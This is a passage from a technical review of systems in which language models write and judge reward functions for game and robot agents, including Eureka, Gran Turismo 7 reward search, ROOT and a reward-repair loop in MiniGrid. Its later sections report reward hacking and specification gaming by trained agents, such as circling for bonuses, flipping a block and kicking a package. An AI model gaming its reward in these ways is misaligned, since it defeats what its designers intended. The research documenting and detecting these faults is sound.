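With 80 programs, Eureka scored 6.59 for running and 19.24 for turning an object. R²E reached about the same running speed and a better turning score with 40 programs, so it needed roughly half as many training runs on these two tasks. But raising R²E's limit from 80 to 120 programs increased its running speed by 0.72, more than its lead of 0.54 over RF-Agent. A studio with spare computing power might gain as much from a longer search as from a newer method.

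### Reward programs for games

These benchmarks give the language model tidy variables and a simulator that runs thousands of times faster than a typical game. Minecraft is less convenient. An agent looking for diamonds may explore underground for a long time without reward and can easily die in lava.

In *Auto MC-Reward* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues use language models in three roles to train Minecraft agents. A designer writes the reward as a Python function, and a critic checks the code for errors and contradictions before training starts. An analyser then studies records of the agent's attempts and suggests why they failed. If the agent keeps walking into lava, for example, the designer can add a penalty for getting close to it. Agents trained this way became better at finding diamonds while avoiding lava, and at finding the trees and animals that are scarce on the game's plains.

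This feedback contains information that Eureka's summaries lack. Component values can show that episodes end early but may not show that lava is the reason. Checking the code before training also matters more when each run is slow.

*PCGRLLM* (2025) uses a language model to write rewards for an agent that builds two-dimensional game levels rather than playing them. The reward measures how well a finished level fits a short story. The language model turns the story into reward code, then revises the code after receiving feedback on the levels. For a story about a hero who must get past a monster to reach a treasure, the reward might check that all three are present and that a path connects them. Feedback improved the results with both language models tested, and helped far more with the one whose first attempts were weaker.

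Level building suits this approach in that a program can inspect a finished level directly. But a level can contain everything the story mentions and still be dull to play, so the designer has to look at the result.

### Could the model be remembering published rewards?

Most of the robot tasks come from public benchmarks whose human-written rewards are online. If a language model's training data included these rewards, the model could repeat or adapt them, and would then do worse on a studio's unreleased game.

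Ma and colleagues argue that Eureka is unlikely to have copied human-written rewards from its language model's training data. Both of their benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when the training data for their version of GPT-4 ended. Simple copying would also not explain why Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, especially on harder tasks, or why a few that correlated negatively performed much better than the human rewards.

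Some of the robots are older than the benchmarks, which weakens the argument from dates. Ant, the four-legged robot in the running task, appeared in a widely used set of environments in 2016. The argument also doesn't apply to newer models, because GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Max (the model behind R²E) all came out after the benchmarks. Ma and colleagues had also promised to publish every reward that Eureka generated.

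Gao and colleagues tested the question more directly by giving Ant two new tasks: lying on its back with its feet in the air, and running to a checkpoint and back to its starting point. They used GPT-4o mini and the same number of training runs as before. The table shows success rates.

| Task | Fitness metric as reward | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie on its back | 12% | 64% | 59% | 73% |
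| Run out and return | 5% | 52% | 63% | 82% |

All three systems did far better than training on the fitness metric alone, so they were not limited to the benchmark's own tasks. Lying down is an imperfect test of this, though, because Text2Reward included it among its six behaviours, published the generated code in 2023, and discussed which way up the robot should be. Running out and back is probably a better test, but the robot and its variables were still familiar, and there was no human reward for comparison.

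The vehicle task in the previous section is closer to what a studio would face, since GPT-4o wrote working reward code for a custom environment. A more decisive experiment would compare the model's rewards with an expert's on both a public benchmark and an unreleased game of similar difficulty. If the model beat the expert only on the benchmark, its memory of the benchmark would be a likely explanation.

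## How can a system tell whether the behaviour is what was asked for?

Eureka needs a fitness metric to choose between reward programs. For some behaviours, defining that metric is about as hard as writing the reward. Scoring a racing driver's sportsmanship requires a definition of blame for a collision, and scoring a four-legged robot's trot requires a definition of how its steps should be timed. People often recognise such behaviour when they see it, so researchers have tried using a language model or a vision-language model to judge it.

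### A language model as the reward

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a language model, GPT-3, in place of reward code. The prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's description or examples of the behaviour they want, a text description of the episode, and a question asking whether the episode fits what the user wanted. A program turns the answer into a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no.

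In one test, agents had to negotiate over books, hats and balls in a particular style. A stubborn agent, for example, should keep repeating the same proposal, while a versatile one should never repeat a proposal. For each style, researchers gave GPT-3 three example negotiations, each labelled yes or no for whether it fit the style, with a short explanation. GPT-3's judgements matched the researchers' definitions 90% of the time. Agents trained on those judgements negotiated in the right style 80% of the time, close to the 84% for agents trained directly on the definitions. A conventional classifier trained on the same three examples was right only 50% of the time and needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3's accuracy.

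The classifier also shows why a judge's accuracy can mislead. For the versatile style, it rejected 96% of the negotiations. About 70% did not fit the style, so its accuracy was similar to GPT-3's. But an agent that almost never gets a reward has little to learn from, and the agents trained with the classifier did much worse than those trained with GPT-3.

Ten people then tried the method. Each chose a negotiating style, picked three example negotiations and explained whether each one fitted the style. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the resulting agents 3.72 on average for matching their style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained with the yes and no answers swapped. The examples clearly influenced the agents, but scoring higher than agents trained to do the opposite is a weak test.

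Yes-or-no answers can also produce false positives. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model that answered yes or no about robot videos labelled too many failures as successes. The researchers reduced these errors by counting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

If a model provides the reward, it has to judge every training episode, which becomes impractical when an agent needs many of them. There is also no reward code for anyone to read or correct. An alternative is to train with reward code and have the model judge only the finished policies.

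### Choosing between drivers in Gran Turismo 7

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a realistic racing game. (Michel Ma, the lead author, is not the Ma who led the work on Eureka.) Most of the team worked at Sony AI, which had already built GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward function that experts had refined over a long period. The new system received only a deliberately vague instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

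Each run of the search has four rounds:

1. GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the variables available for the cars and the track. It writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of several components, and corrects any that crash.
2. A filter keeps the five rewards that agree best with the judge's earlier preferences.
3. The system trains an agent on each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of agents, ten pairs in all, and picks the better driver in each.
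5. A program combines these preferences into a ranking and selects the top agent.
6. A person watches this agent and writes comments.
7. The comments, the agent's reward code and the record of its training go into the prompt for the next round.

After the fourth round, the researchers train new agents on the winning reward for five times as long as during the search.

Ma and colleagues did not give GPT-4o the game's source code, arguing that complex games rarely have code tidy enough to put in a prompt, though they did give the variables clear names and comments.

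The judge evaluates only the first lap or the first three minutes of a race, whichever is shorter, so it doesn't take later driving into account. It receives ten frames per second, along with the game's data for each frame. This is too much for one prompt, so the system cuts the recording into 15-second clips. GPT-4.1 describes one clip from each driver and compares them. A language model then reads all the descriptions and names the better driver, without the option of a tie. The researchers found it important to show the clips in pairs, because a description with some mistakes can still make clear which driver did better.

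### Turning preferences into a ranking

The system ranks the agents with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives every agent i a strength s_i and assumes that the chance of agent i beating agent j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A program then finds the strengths that make the judge's choices most probable. Suppose agent A wins three of its four comparisons, agents B, C and D win two each, and agent E wins one. The strengths are then about 2.5 for A, 1 for B, C and D, and 0.4 for E. A's chance of beating B is therefore 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%. A's predicted chances against the other four agents add up to three, the number of comparisons it won.

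When a judge compares every pair exactly once, as in Gran Turismo, counting wins gives the same ranking as the model. The model is more useful when some pairs are missing or repeated. *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses it to rank robot policies from repeated comparisons by a vision-language model. Both videos in a pair show the same task from the same starting position, so neither policy benefits from an easier start.

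### Checking a reward before training

The filter in step 2 uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, the score that helped practitioners tune Lunar Lander weights in Muslimani and colleagues' study. It measures how often a reward agrees with a judge about which of two recorded rollouts is better. If the reward agrees on P out of n pairs, the version used for Gran Turismo is

σ = (2P − n) / n

A reward that matches 8 of 10 preferences scores (16 − 10) / 10 = 0.6. Matching all ten gives 1, matching five gives 0, and matching none gives −1.

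Muslimani and colleagues, who introduced the coefficient, use a driving example. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes on 10% of trips has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above staying parked. Suppose a designer would rather the car stayed parked than take that risk, but otherwise agrees with the reward's ranking. The four options form six pairs, and the reward orders five of them as the designer does, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. Setting the return for a crash below −90 would rank staying parked above the risky driver and raise the coefficient to 1.

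Muslimani and colleagues proved that rescaling the reward or adding potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged, as long as the rollouts start from the same distribution of states. Their original formula also allows for ties.

The coefficient takes little compute because it needs only the reward code and existing recordings. In Gran Turismo, however, the filter had too few preferences to work with. When Ma and colleagues pooled the 400 preferences from all their runs and drew samples of different sizes, the coefficient predicted the judge's choices clearly better than chance only when the sample had about 100 preferences. This result may be optimistic, since the samples came from the same 400 preferences that the filter had to predict.

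A single run collected ten preferences in each of four rounds, or 40 in total. The last ten arrived after the final filtering step, so the filter had 0, 10, 20 and 30 preferences to use in successive rounds. The researchers conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results.

The judge could have provided more preferences without more agents being trained. It compared agents only within each round, but 15 agents existed by the start of the fourth round, enough for 105 different pairs. Because these pairs would share the same 15 recordings, they would give the filter less information than 105 independent comparisons. *CoRe* (2026) also ranks candidate rewards by their agreement with preferences from a vision-language model, to avoid training an agent on each reward.

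Two rewards that agree closely on recorded behaviour can still produce different behaviour after training. The Gran Turismo study took the final rewards from two poor runs and adjusted only their weights until both correlated almost perfectly with the best reward on recorded races, then trained new agents with them. In one case, retuning improved performance. In the other, the agent finished higher but spent more time in collisions than the best reward would suggest.

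### What ten runs produced

The researchers ran three versions of the system ten times each. The first was the full system. The second wrote and trained only one reward per round, so it needed no filter or judge, but it kept the human comments. The third was the full system, but it replaced the human comments with a language model's summary of the driving.

To test the results, each final agent raced four laps, starting in last place behind 19 of the game's standard opponents. The test measured how long the agent was in contact with other cars and how long it was off the track. An agent that exceeded the limit on either counted as invalid and got last place.

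| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's distance from the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy's distance from the leader was 318 metres on average. A human expert with 25 years' experience of the series averaged 549 metres.

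The human comments made the clearest difference. The system produced 10 valid agents with them and 3 without, and a gap at least that large would appear only about 0.3% of the time if the comments had no effect. The benefit of searching through more rewards is less certain. Three agents from the full system beat GT Sophy, compared with one from the single-reward version, but a result at least this favourable to the full system would occur about 29% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

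The comparison may overstate the need for a person. The language model that wrote the automatic summary was prompted not to say whether any behaviour was good or bad, and it might have helped more if it had been allowed to criticise the driving. One of the paper's authors, who knew both the game and the method, wrote the human comments, so another user's comments might have helped less.

The limits on contact and off-track time favoured GT Sophy. The researchers trained five GT Sophy agents and set each limit at the highest value among them, so GT Sophy could never fail. This makes the three wins more impressive. But contact time doesn't show who caused a collision, so an agent that stays within the limits may still drive unfairly.

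All these races used the same game, car and track. The system also produced agents that raced in reverse and agents that drifted as much as possible, but the researchers ran each search once and judged the results by watching them.

### How closely the judge agrees with people

To check the judge, Ma and colleagues took ten random rounds from the full system's runs, which gave 100 pairs of agents. Ten people who knew the game watched the videos and chose the better driver, with at least two people judging each pair.

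| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Between people | 78.54% |
| Model with video and game data, against people | 74.14% |
| Model with game data only, against people | 71.48% |
| Model with video only, against people | 62.96% |

The judge comes close to human agreement when it has all the data, whereas guessing would give 50%. It depends mostly on the game data. Adding video raised agreement by less than three points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs, and video alone was only 13 points better than guessing. A studio whose game doesn't record detailed data should therefore expect a much weaker judge, even though people can judge the behaviour from video.

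A judge that always sided with the majority could agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between people is not the upper limit for the model that the researchers describe. Suppose there is a common view of each pair, and each person independently matches it 88% of the time. Two people would then agree 79% of the time, roughly as they did here, but a judge that always matched the common view would agree with each of them 88% of the time. On the same assumption, the model matches the common view about 82% of the time with full data and 67% with video alone.

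Judges also agree less when success depends on fine detail. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), vision-language models mostly agreed on simple robot tasks but diverged on ones that involved stacking, contact or soft objects. The researchers therefore used the two models that agreed most with each other. This makes the scores more stable, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

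### Setting the weights from preferences

GPT-4o wrote very similar rewards for Gran Turismo. All 200 rewards that the researchers analysed included components for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91% included one for smooth driving. With retuned weights, the rewards correlated almost perfectly on average with the best reward the system had found. Much of the search was therefore over weights, which GPT-4o chose without any special procedure.

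A program can instead fit the weights to the preferences. The alignment coefficient is awkward for this because it counts matches, and a small change of weights usually leaves the count the same. In their Lunar Lander paper, Muslimani and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which averages this quantity over all pairs:

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two rollouts. The label y is 1 if the judge prefers the first and −1 if the second. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. The program adjusts the weights to maximize the average.

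The usual method applies the Bradley–Terry model to the returns, so a pair that the reward ranks badly wrong keeps a strong influence on the weights, even if the label is a mistake. With Soft-TAC, that influence fades because tanh flattens out.

Muslimani and colleagues tested Soft-TAC and the usual method in Gran Turismo 7. They first fitted one weight, for progress along the track, to 1,429 preferences for faster laps and left the other weights unchanged. With the default weight of 1, agents averaged 276.0 seconds per lap. The usual method set the weight to 0.5, and the resulting agents averaged 277.7 seconds. Soft-TAC set it to 7, and the resulting agents averaged 270.7 seconds.

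Soft-TAC fitted two weights to 118 preferences about driving style. For an aggressive style, it raised the weight for overtaking from 0.5 to 2.7 and almost removed the collision penalty. For a timid style, it removed the reward for overtaking and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4. The aggressive agents attempted far more overtakes and finished higher than the timid ones, but they also had more collisions and spent more time off the track.

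The preferences came from recordings of 19 cars, but the weights also worked when the researchers trained agents to drive all 552 cars in the game. This is modest evidence that weights fitted to preferences can work for other vehicles. However, the track stayed the same, and the researchers derived the labels from lap times and driving statistics. Labels from a vision-language model would contain more mistakes.

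### Asking the judge what went wrong

A preference shows which agent is better but not how to improve it. In Gran Turismo, the person's comments provided that guidance. Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent to produce similar feedback automatically.

The system uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks and write reward code with components for them. After the agent trains, GPT-5 receives images from each rollout alongside the values of the reward components, scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 may reword one subtask before it revises the code. This cycle runs five times.

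In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. One trained policy leaned its torso on the box to push it forward. GPT-5 gave that subtask 0.5 because the hands were barely touching the box. It then rewrote the subtask to require both hands and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right 0.1, the multiplier is 0.1 rather than their average of 0.5, so pushing with one hand gets very little reward.

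Lee and colleagues compared the system with Eureka, using the same language model and amount of computing for both. GPT-4.1 rated how well videos of the trained policies matched the instruction, and each benchmark's own program checked whether the task succeeded. On 12 short tasks with a robot arm, the Reward Design Agent scored 0.95 for alignment and Eureka 0.87, with success rates of 0.90 and 0.87. The differences were larger on four humanoid tasks:

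| Task | Alignment, Reward Design Agent | Alignment, Eureka | Success, Reward Design Agent | Success, Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Delivering a package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Opening a door | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The package task shows why a judge is useful. Both systems got the package to its target almost every time, but Eureka's robot kicked or threw it, which the success check couldn't detect.

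A judge can be wrong, as in the basketball task, where the robot had to catch the ball and throw it into the basket. The Reward Design Agent's policy never made a basket, and Lee and colleagues say that rewards for catching discouraged it from throwing. GPT-4.1, the judge, still gave it full marks for following the instruction. Without this task, the Reward Design Agent's lead over Eureka in alignment falls from 0.23 to 0.14.

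No people rated the videos, and the rating scale is unclear. Lee and colleagues say they divided ratings from 1 to 5 by five, so no score should be below 0.2, yet several are close to 0. They also describe 60 ratings per task, but every task's score matches a multiple of 1/24, allowing for rounding, which suggests that the results came from fewer ratings or a coarser scale.

Even so, looking at the rollouts seems to help. On the package task and a charger-plugging task, adding visual analysis to a Eureka-style search raised average success, which is measured without GPT-4.1, from 0.55 to 0.83. Adding subtasks raised it to 1.00, but this second gain is doubtful because the full system averaged only 0.83 on the same two tasks in the main experiment.

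### ROOT: remembering earlier attempts

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia et al., 2026) combines visual feedback with a record of every attempt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet writes the rewards, and Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of the trained policies from several angles and describes what is wrong. The system stores each reward, its results and the description in a tree. Before writing the next reward, Claude reads the tree, chooses an earlier attempt to build on and plans a change. Claude is prompted to trust measurements over the video description when they conflict, so if the description suggests good walking but the measured speed is near zero, it should conclude that the robot isn't walking.

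The researchers tested ROOT on seven movement tasks, including trotting and cantering with a four-legged robot and crawling sideways like a crab. Three other vision-language models graded the final policies from 1 to 5 for posture and coordination. ROOT averaged 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the best of five earlier systems, which was Language to Rewards. The researchers also calculated an accuracy score from the simulator's own data. For trotting, the two measures disagreed sharply:

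| System | Model judges' score | Accuracy from simulator data |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| CARD | 4.67 | 79.5% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

The accuracy score multiplies four components, for staying upright, matching the requested speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly, so a low score doesn't prove that the robot moved its feet in the wrong order. A mediocre 0.56 on all four would give about 10%. But the judges could barely distinguish a policy with an accuracy of 9.8% from one with 86.8%, so the high scores they gave are weak evidence of a good trot.

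People also compared videos from ROOT and the earlier systems on three tasks: the crab crawl, a spider-like crawl and the canter. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. The model judges' ratings favoured ROOT much more clearly on these tasks, by 0.7 to 1.5 points over the average of the other systems. Sadikoglu and colleagues don't report how many people took part, so the uncertainty in these percentages is unknown.

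ROOT's memory seems to matter more than its visual feedback. On the same three tasks, removing the record of earlier attempts reduced average accuracy from 51.2% to 10.7%, and removing the video feedback as well reduced it to 1.9%. However, the researchers did not test ROOT with its memory but without video. Their error bars cover only repeated tests of the selected policy, not repeated searches.

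### When similar models guide and grade

Choosing the best of many candidates also favours those that the judge happens to overrate. Suppose a search produces 20 equally good policies, and the judge's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest rating will be about 0.93 points too high on average. If a second model grades the winner, its ratings will show no improvement on average when its errors are unrelated to the first model's. They will show a false improvement of about 0.47 points when the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the full 0.93 points when the errors are identical.

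ROOT beat the best earlier system by 0.58 points, so an effect of this size would matter. The actual size is unknown because nobody measured how closely the guiding model's errors were related to the grading model's. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the grader instead of GPT-5 to reduce this bias, but both models come from OpenAI. Sadikoglu and colleagues used a more varied panel, although one of its three models, Gemma, comes from Google, which also makes Gemini. Models from different companies can also share a weakness, such as trouble seeing which feet touch the ground at the same time.

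*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studies the problem in robots that repeatedly improve their own policies. A judge inside the loop decides whether to keep each new policy, and a sealed judge outside it checks the decision. After an update whose data contained no failures, one judge, a success classifier, accepted all 36 failures of the next generation, while every other judge rejected them all.

A small vision-language model did better in the same role. It kept 3 of 15 new policies, none of which the sealed judge rejected, but it discarded two real improvements. A judge inside the loop can therefore be too cautious instead of inflating the results. The researchers needed the sealed judge to tell which error each judge was making.

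The Gran Turismo study has the best outside checks of the three systems, because its final test used race statistics and the researchers also compared the judge with people. However, they picked rounds at random for that comparison and reported one overall figure, which doesn't show whether the judge became less reliable in later rounds, after the search had more chances to find driving that misled it.

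## What goes wrong with rewards that a language model writes?

A judge can reject an agent that behaves badly, but someone still has to find the fault in its reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treated generated rewards as programs to debug. They sorted the faults into types and tested whether a language model could repair them after a short training run.

The main tests used MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The game rewards only reaching the goal, so the language model had to add rewards for intermediate steps.

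### Three types of fault

Reward flooding means paying the agent at every step for something that should earn a reward once or not at all. A simplified example:

```python
if state["has_key"]: shaped_reward += 0.05
```

Over 300 steps this bonus adds up to 15, while reaching the goal earns 1, so the agent earns more by standing still with the key than by finishing.

One function in the study, written by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a smaller bonus of 0.01 per step for holding the key. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, 300 steps of that bonus are worth 0.95. An agent that opens the door immediately and reaches the goal ten steps later gets 0.25 for the door and about 0.90 for the goal, so finishing is still slightly better. But an agent that hasn't yet found the goal can rely only on the bonus, which may hinder its learning. Another function gave 0.02 for every step forward. The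 agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

The second fault is misreading the environment's interface, the variables and action numbers that the code can use:

```python
if info.get("has_key"): shaped_reward += 0.2   # the real field is "carrying"
```

Python returns an empty value for the missing field, so the program runs without an error but never awards the bonus. Models also misinterpreted the action numbers, for example by treating 0 as a direction of movement when it means "turn left".

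The third fault is shaping too weak to matter:

```python
if picked_up_key_now: shaped_reward += 0.001
```

Wang and colleagues labelled 49 reward functions that had gone through repair. They found 23 cases of flooding, 17 misreadings and one case of weak shaping. The other eight were mixed or had no clear fault. Misreadings were the main problem in MiniGrid, and flooding in simulated robot tasks.

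### The repair loop

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a description of the puzzle and writes a reward function. A program runs it on sample inputs and asks for another attempt if it crashes.
2. PPO trains an agent on the reward for 500 episodes.
3. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise, a program looks for signs of trouble. If the average reward is above 0.5 and success is below 20%, it warns of reward hacking. If the average reward is below 0.1 and success is below 10%, it warns that the shaping is too weak.
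5. The model receives its own code, the training results, any warnings and a fixed list of common faults, and revises the code.
6. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains from scratch on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

A third warning, for stalled learning, requires more than 1,000 trial episodes, so it never appeared in these tests.

The table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten seeds. "One-shot" means the model wrote the reward without revising it.

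| Puzzle | No shaping | One-shot | Repaired | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 64.3% | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

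On two further puzzles, no method reached 1%.

One-shot rewards hurt performance on DoorKey-5×5, which agents could solve without help. The standard deviation was 31 points, so one or two bad rewards probably caused most of the drop. On FourRooms, where the agent only has to find its way through several rooms, every kind of shaping, including the hand-written reward, lowered success.

Repair helped most on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. It used up to 1,500 extra episodes, but training with one-shot rewards for just as long gave only 57.9% and 54.8% on these tasks, respectively.

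The DoorKey-8×8 result is also consistent. Average success was between 93% and 100% in four smaller or later tests of the repair loop. The KeyCorridor result is much less certain. Five further tests, with three to ten seeds each, averaged between 40% and 71%, so the 86.7% in the main table looks like luck.

### How much do the warnings help?

Wang and colleagues tested which part of the feedback mattered by removing the warnings, then also removing the list of common faults. The model still received its code and the training results.

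| Feedback to the model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results, list of faults and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Results and list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

Prompts that named the common faults recovered much of the gain. The remaining benefit of the warnings is uncertain because ten seeds were too few to distinguish the first two rows. On DoorKey-8×8, most of the gap comes from one seed with 1% success, while the other nine averaged 97%.

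The study's worked example also suggests this. The success rate in trial training was 29% with the first reward, 67% with the second and 78% with the third, and the final agent reached 99%. All three trial rates were too high to trigger a warning, so the model apparently made these repairs without one. Also, no warning specifically covers misreading the interface, the main fault in MiniGrid, whereas the fixed list does mention confused action numbers.

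If much of the improvement comes from the list of faults, the model could be given that list from the start. Wang and colleagues tested this on two puzzles with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5, and with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They compared two versions of the method that began with a complete description of the interface and the same advice about faults, but only one revised its reward after trial training. None of the six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. With only ten seeds per comparison, repair may still have a moderate benefit, but a well-informed first attempt is much more competitive with it than the one-shot column suggests.

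Writing three independent rewards and keeping the best reached about 92% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. Neither result was clearly different from repair's.

### When a warning is wrong

Warning the language model about reward hacking can also make its reward worse. In a test with three seeds, removing the warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

One reason may be the warning's thresholds. Suppose a reward function gives 0.5 for picking up the key and 0.5 for opening the door. An agent that does both every time but reaches the goal in only 10% of episodes averages a reward of about 1.1. The program would report reward hacking, although the agent is most of the way to solving the puzzle.

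The problem was more serious in two locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot has to run or hop forward. These tasks have no success condition, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. Average reward was around 2,000, so the warning appeared every time, and the model removed useful parts of the reward in response.

Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether returns fall or stall during the trial. The new rule stopped the false warnings but did not make repaired rewards clearly better than one-shot rewards. Longer training helped the hopping robot far more. Without a generated reward, increasing training from 1,000 to 1,600 episodes raised its return from 453 to 882.

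Giving the model more information about the game can also mislead it. On KeyCorridor, removing text descriptions of events raised the success rate from 55.2% to 86.8% over five seeds. Some of the descriptions reported progress with irrelevant objects, and the model had apparently written rewards based on them.

### Separating bad rewards from bad luck in training

When an agent fails, the designer needs to know whether to replace the reward or train again. Wang and colleagues took five generated rewards and five training seeds and trained an agent on each of the 25 combinations. A smaller example, with invented results, shows how this separates the two causes:

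| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 100% | 98% |
| Reward B | 4% | 2% |

The two rewards differ by 96 points on average and the two seeds by 2, so nearly all the variance comes from the rewards. If A worked only with seed 1 and B only with seed 2, the two rewards would have equal averages, and so would the two seeds. The variance would then fall in the remainder, which includes the effects of particular reward-seed combinations and unexplained chance.

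For the full experiment, the variance due to the rewards is

σ²_reward = (MS_reward − MS_remainder) / 5

MS_reward is five times the variance of the five rewards' average scores. MS_remainder measures the variation left after accounting for the reward averages and the seed averages. The formula subtracts MS_remainder because the rewards' averages would differ slightly by chance even if all five rewards were equally good.

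| Task | Due to the reward | Due to the seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopping | 7% | 30% | 63% |

If an agent fails on DoorKey-8×8, the designer should therefore ask the language model for a different reward, though this is less likely to help on the hopping task. But five rewards give only a rough estimate of the reward's share, with a 95% interval of 66% to 100% on DoorKey-8×8 and 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor.

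### From a request to a loophole

Flooding is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe the wider problem as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, researchers rewarded an agent for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled through the same blocks instead of finishing the race. To get a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the block over instead.

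Reward hacking was already a problem when people wrote the rewards. It becomes more likely as training algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find a loophole that a weak one would miss. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that each shaping term, an extra hint added to the reward, gives the agent something else to exploit. Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, but language models rarely write bonuses in that form.

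Using a language model to write the reward involves several approximations of what the user wants. The instruction leaves out details, the code turns the rest into numbers, and a fitness metric or judge determines which code to keep. During training, the agent learns to exploit gaps in the code, and the search keeps any exploit that the metric or judge doesn't detect.

A recent example is Lee and colleagues' package task, in which the robot trained with Eureka kicked or threw the box. With their own system, the robot succeeded every time within two rounds, but it pushed the box with its torso and scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. More rounds of visual feedback raised that score to 0.68, an improvement that the success rate could not have guided because it was already 100%.

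Rewards can still be wrong when they come directly from a model's judgement. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a robot policy entirely on yes-or-no rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task because the model kept predicting success too early.

### Which checks catch which faults?

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
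|---|---|---|
| Run the code on sample inputs | Crashes and outputs in the wrong format | A misread field that causes no error |
| Log each part of the reward | Bonuses that never pay or swamp the rest | Bonuses of a normal size for the wrong event |
| Compare two actions from the same moment | Bonuses for worthless actions | Consequences many steps later |
| Score recorded rollouts | Flooding, if a recording shows an agent collecting the bonus | Behaviour that nobody recorded |
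| Train briefly and measure success | High reward with little success | Success by unwanted means |
| Watch the trained agent | Unwanted means, such as throwing a package | Details that are hard to see |
| Retrain with new seeds | A lucky result | A fault that appears every time |

The first check adds almost no overhead, and how much it helps depends on which model writes the reward. In Wang and colleagues' comparison with matched prompts, it rejected 29 attempts by DeepSeek V4 Pro and none by Haiku or Opus. Most of the rejections occurred because the program could not find a function in the answer or the code used a disallowed import.

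Scoring recorded rollouts also needs no training. With the 0.05 bonus, an agent that stands still with the key for 300 steps would score far above one that reaches the goal, so comparing two such recordings is enough to expose the fault. In Muslimani and colleagues' study with Hungry Thirsty, 82% of participants preferred having the trajectory alignment coefficient for these comparisons over seeing only the reward.

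*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) tested the comparison of two actions in *Overcooked*, a game in which two chefs cook together. Only three-onion soups earned points, but the simulator's built-in shaping gave a chef a reward of 5 for picking up any cooked soup. Over 150 test episodes, the trained chefs delivered 407 soups, none of which earned points, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

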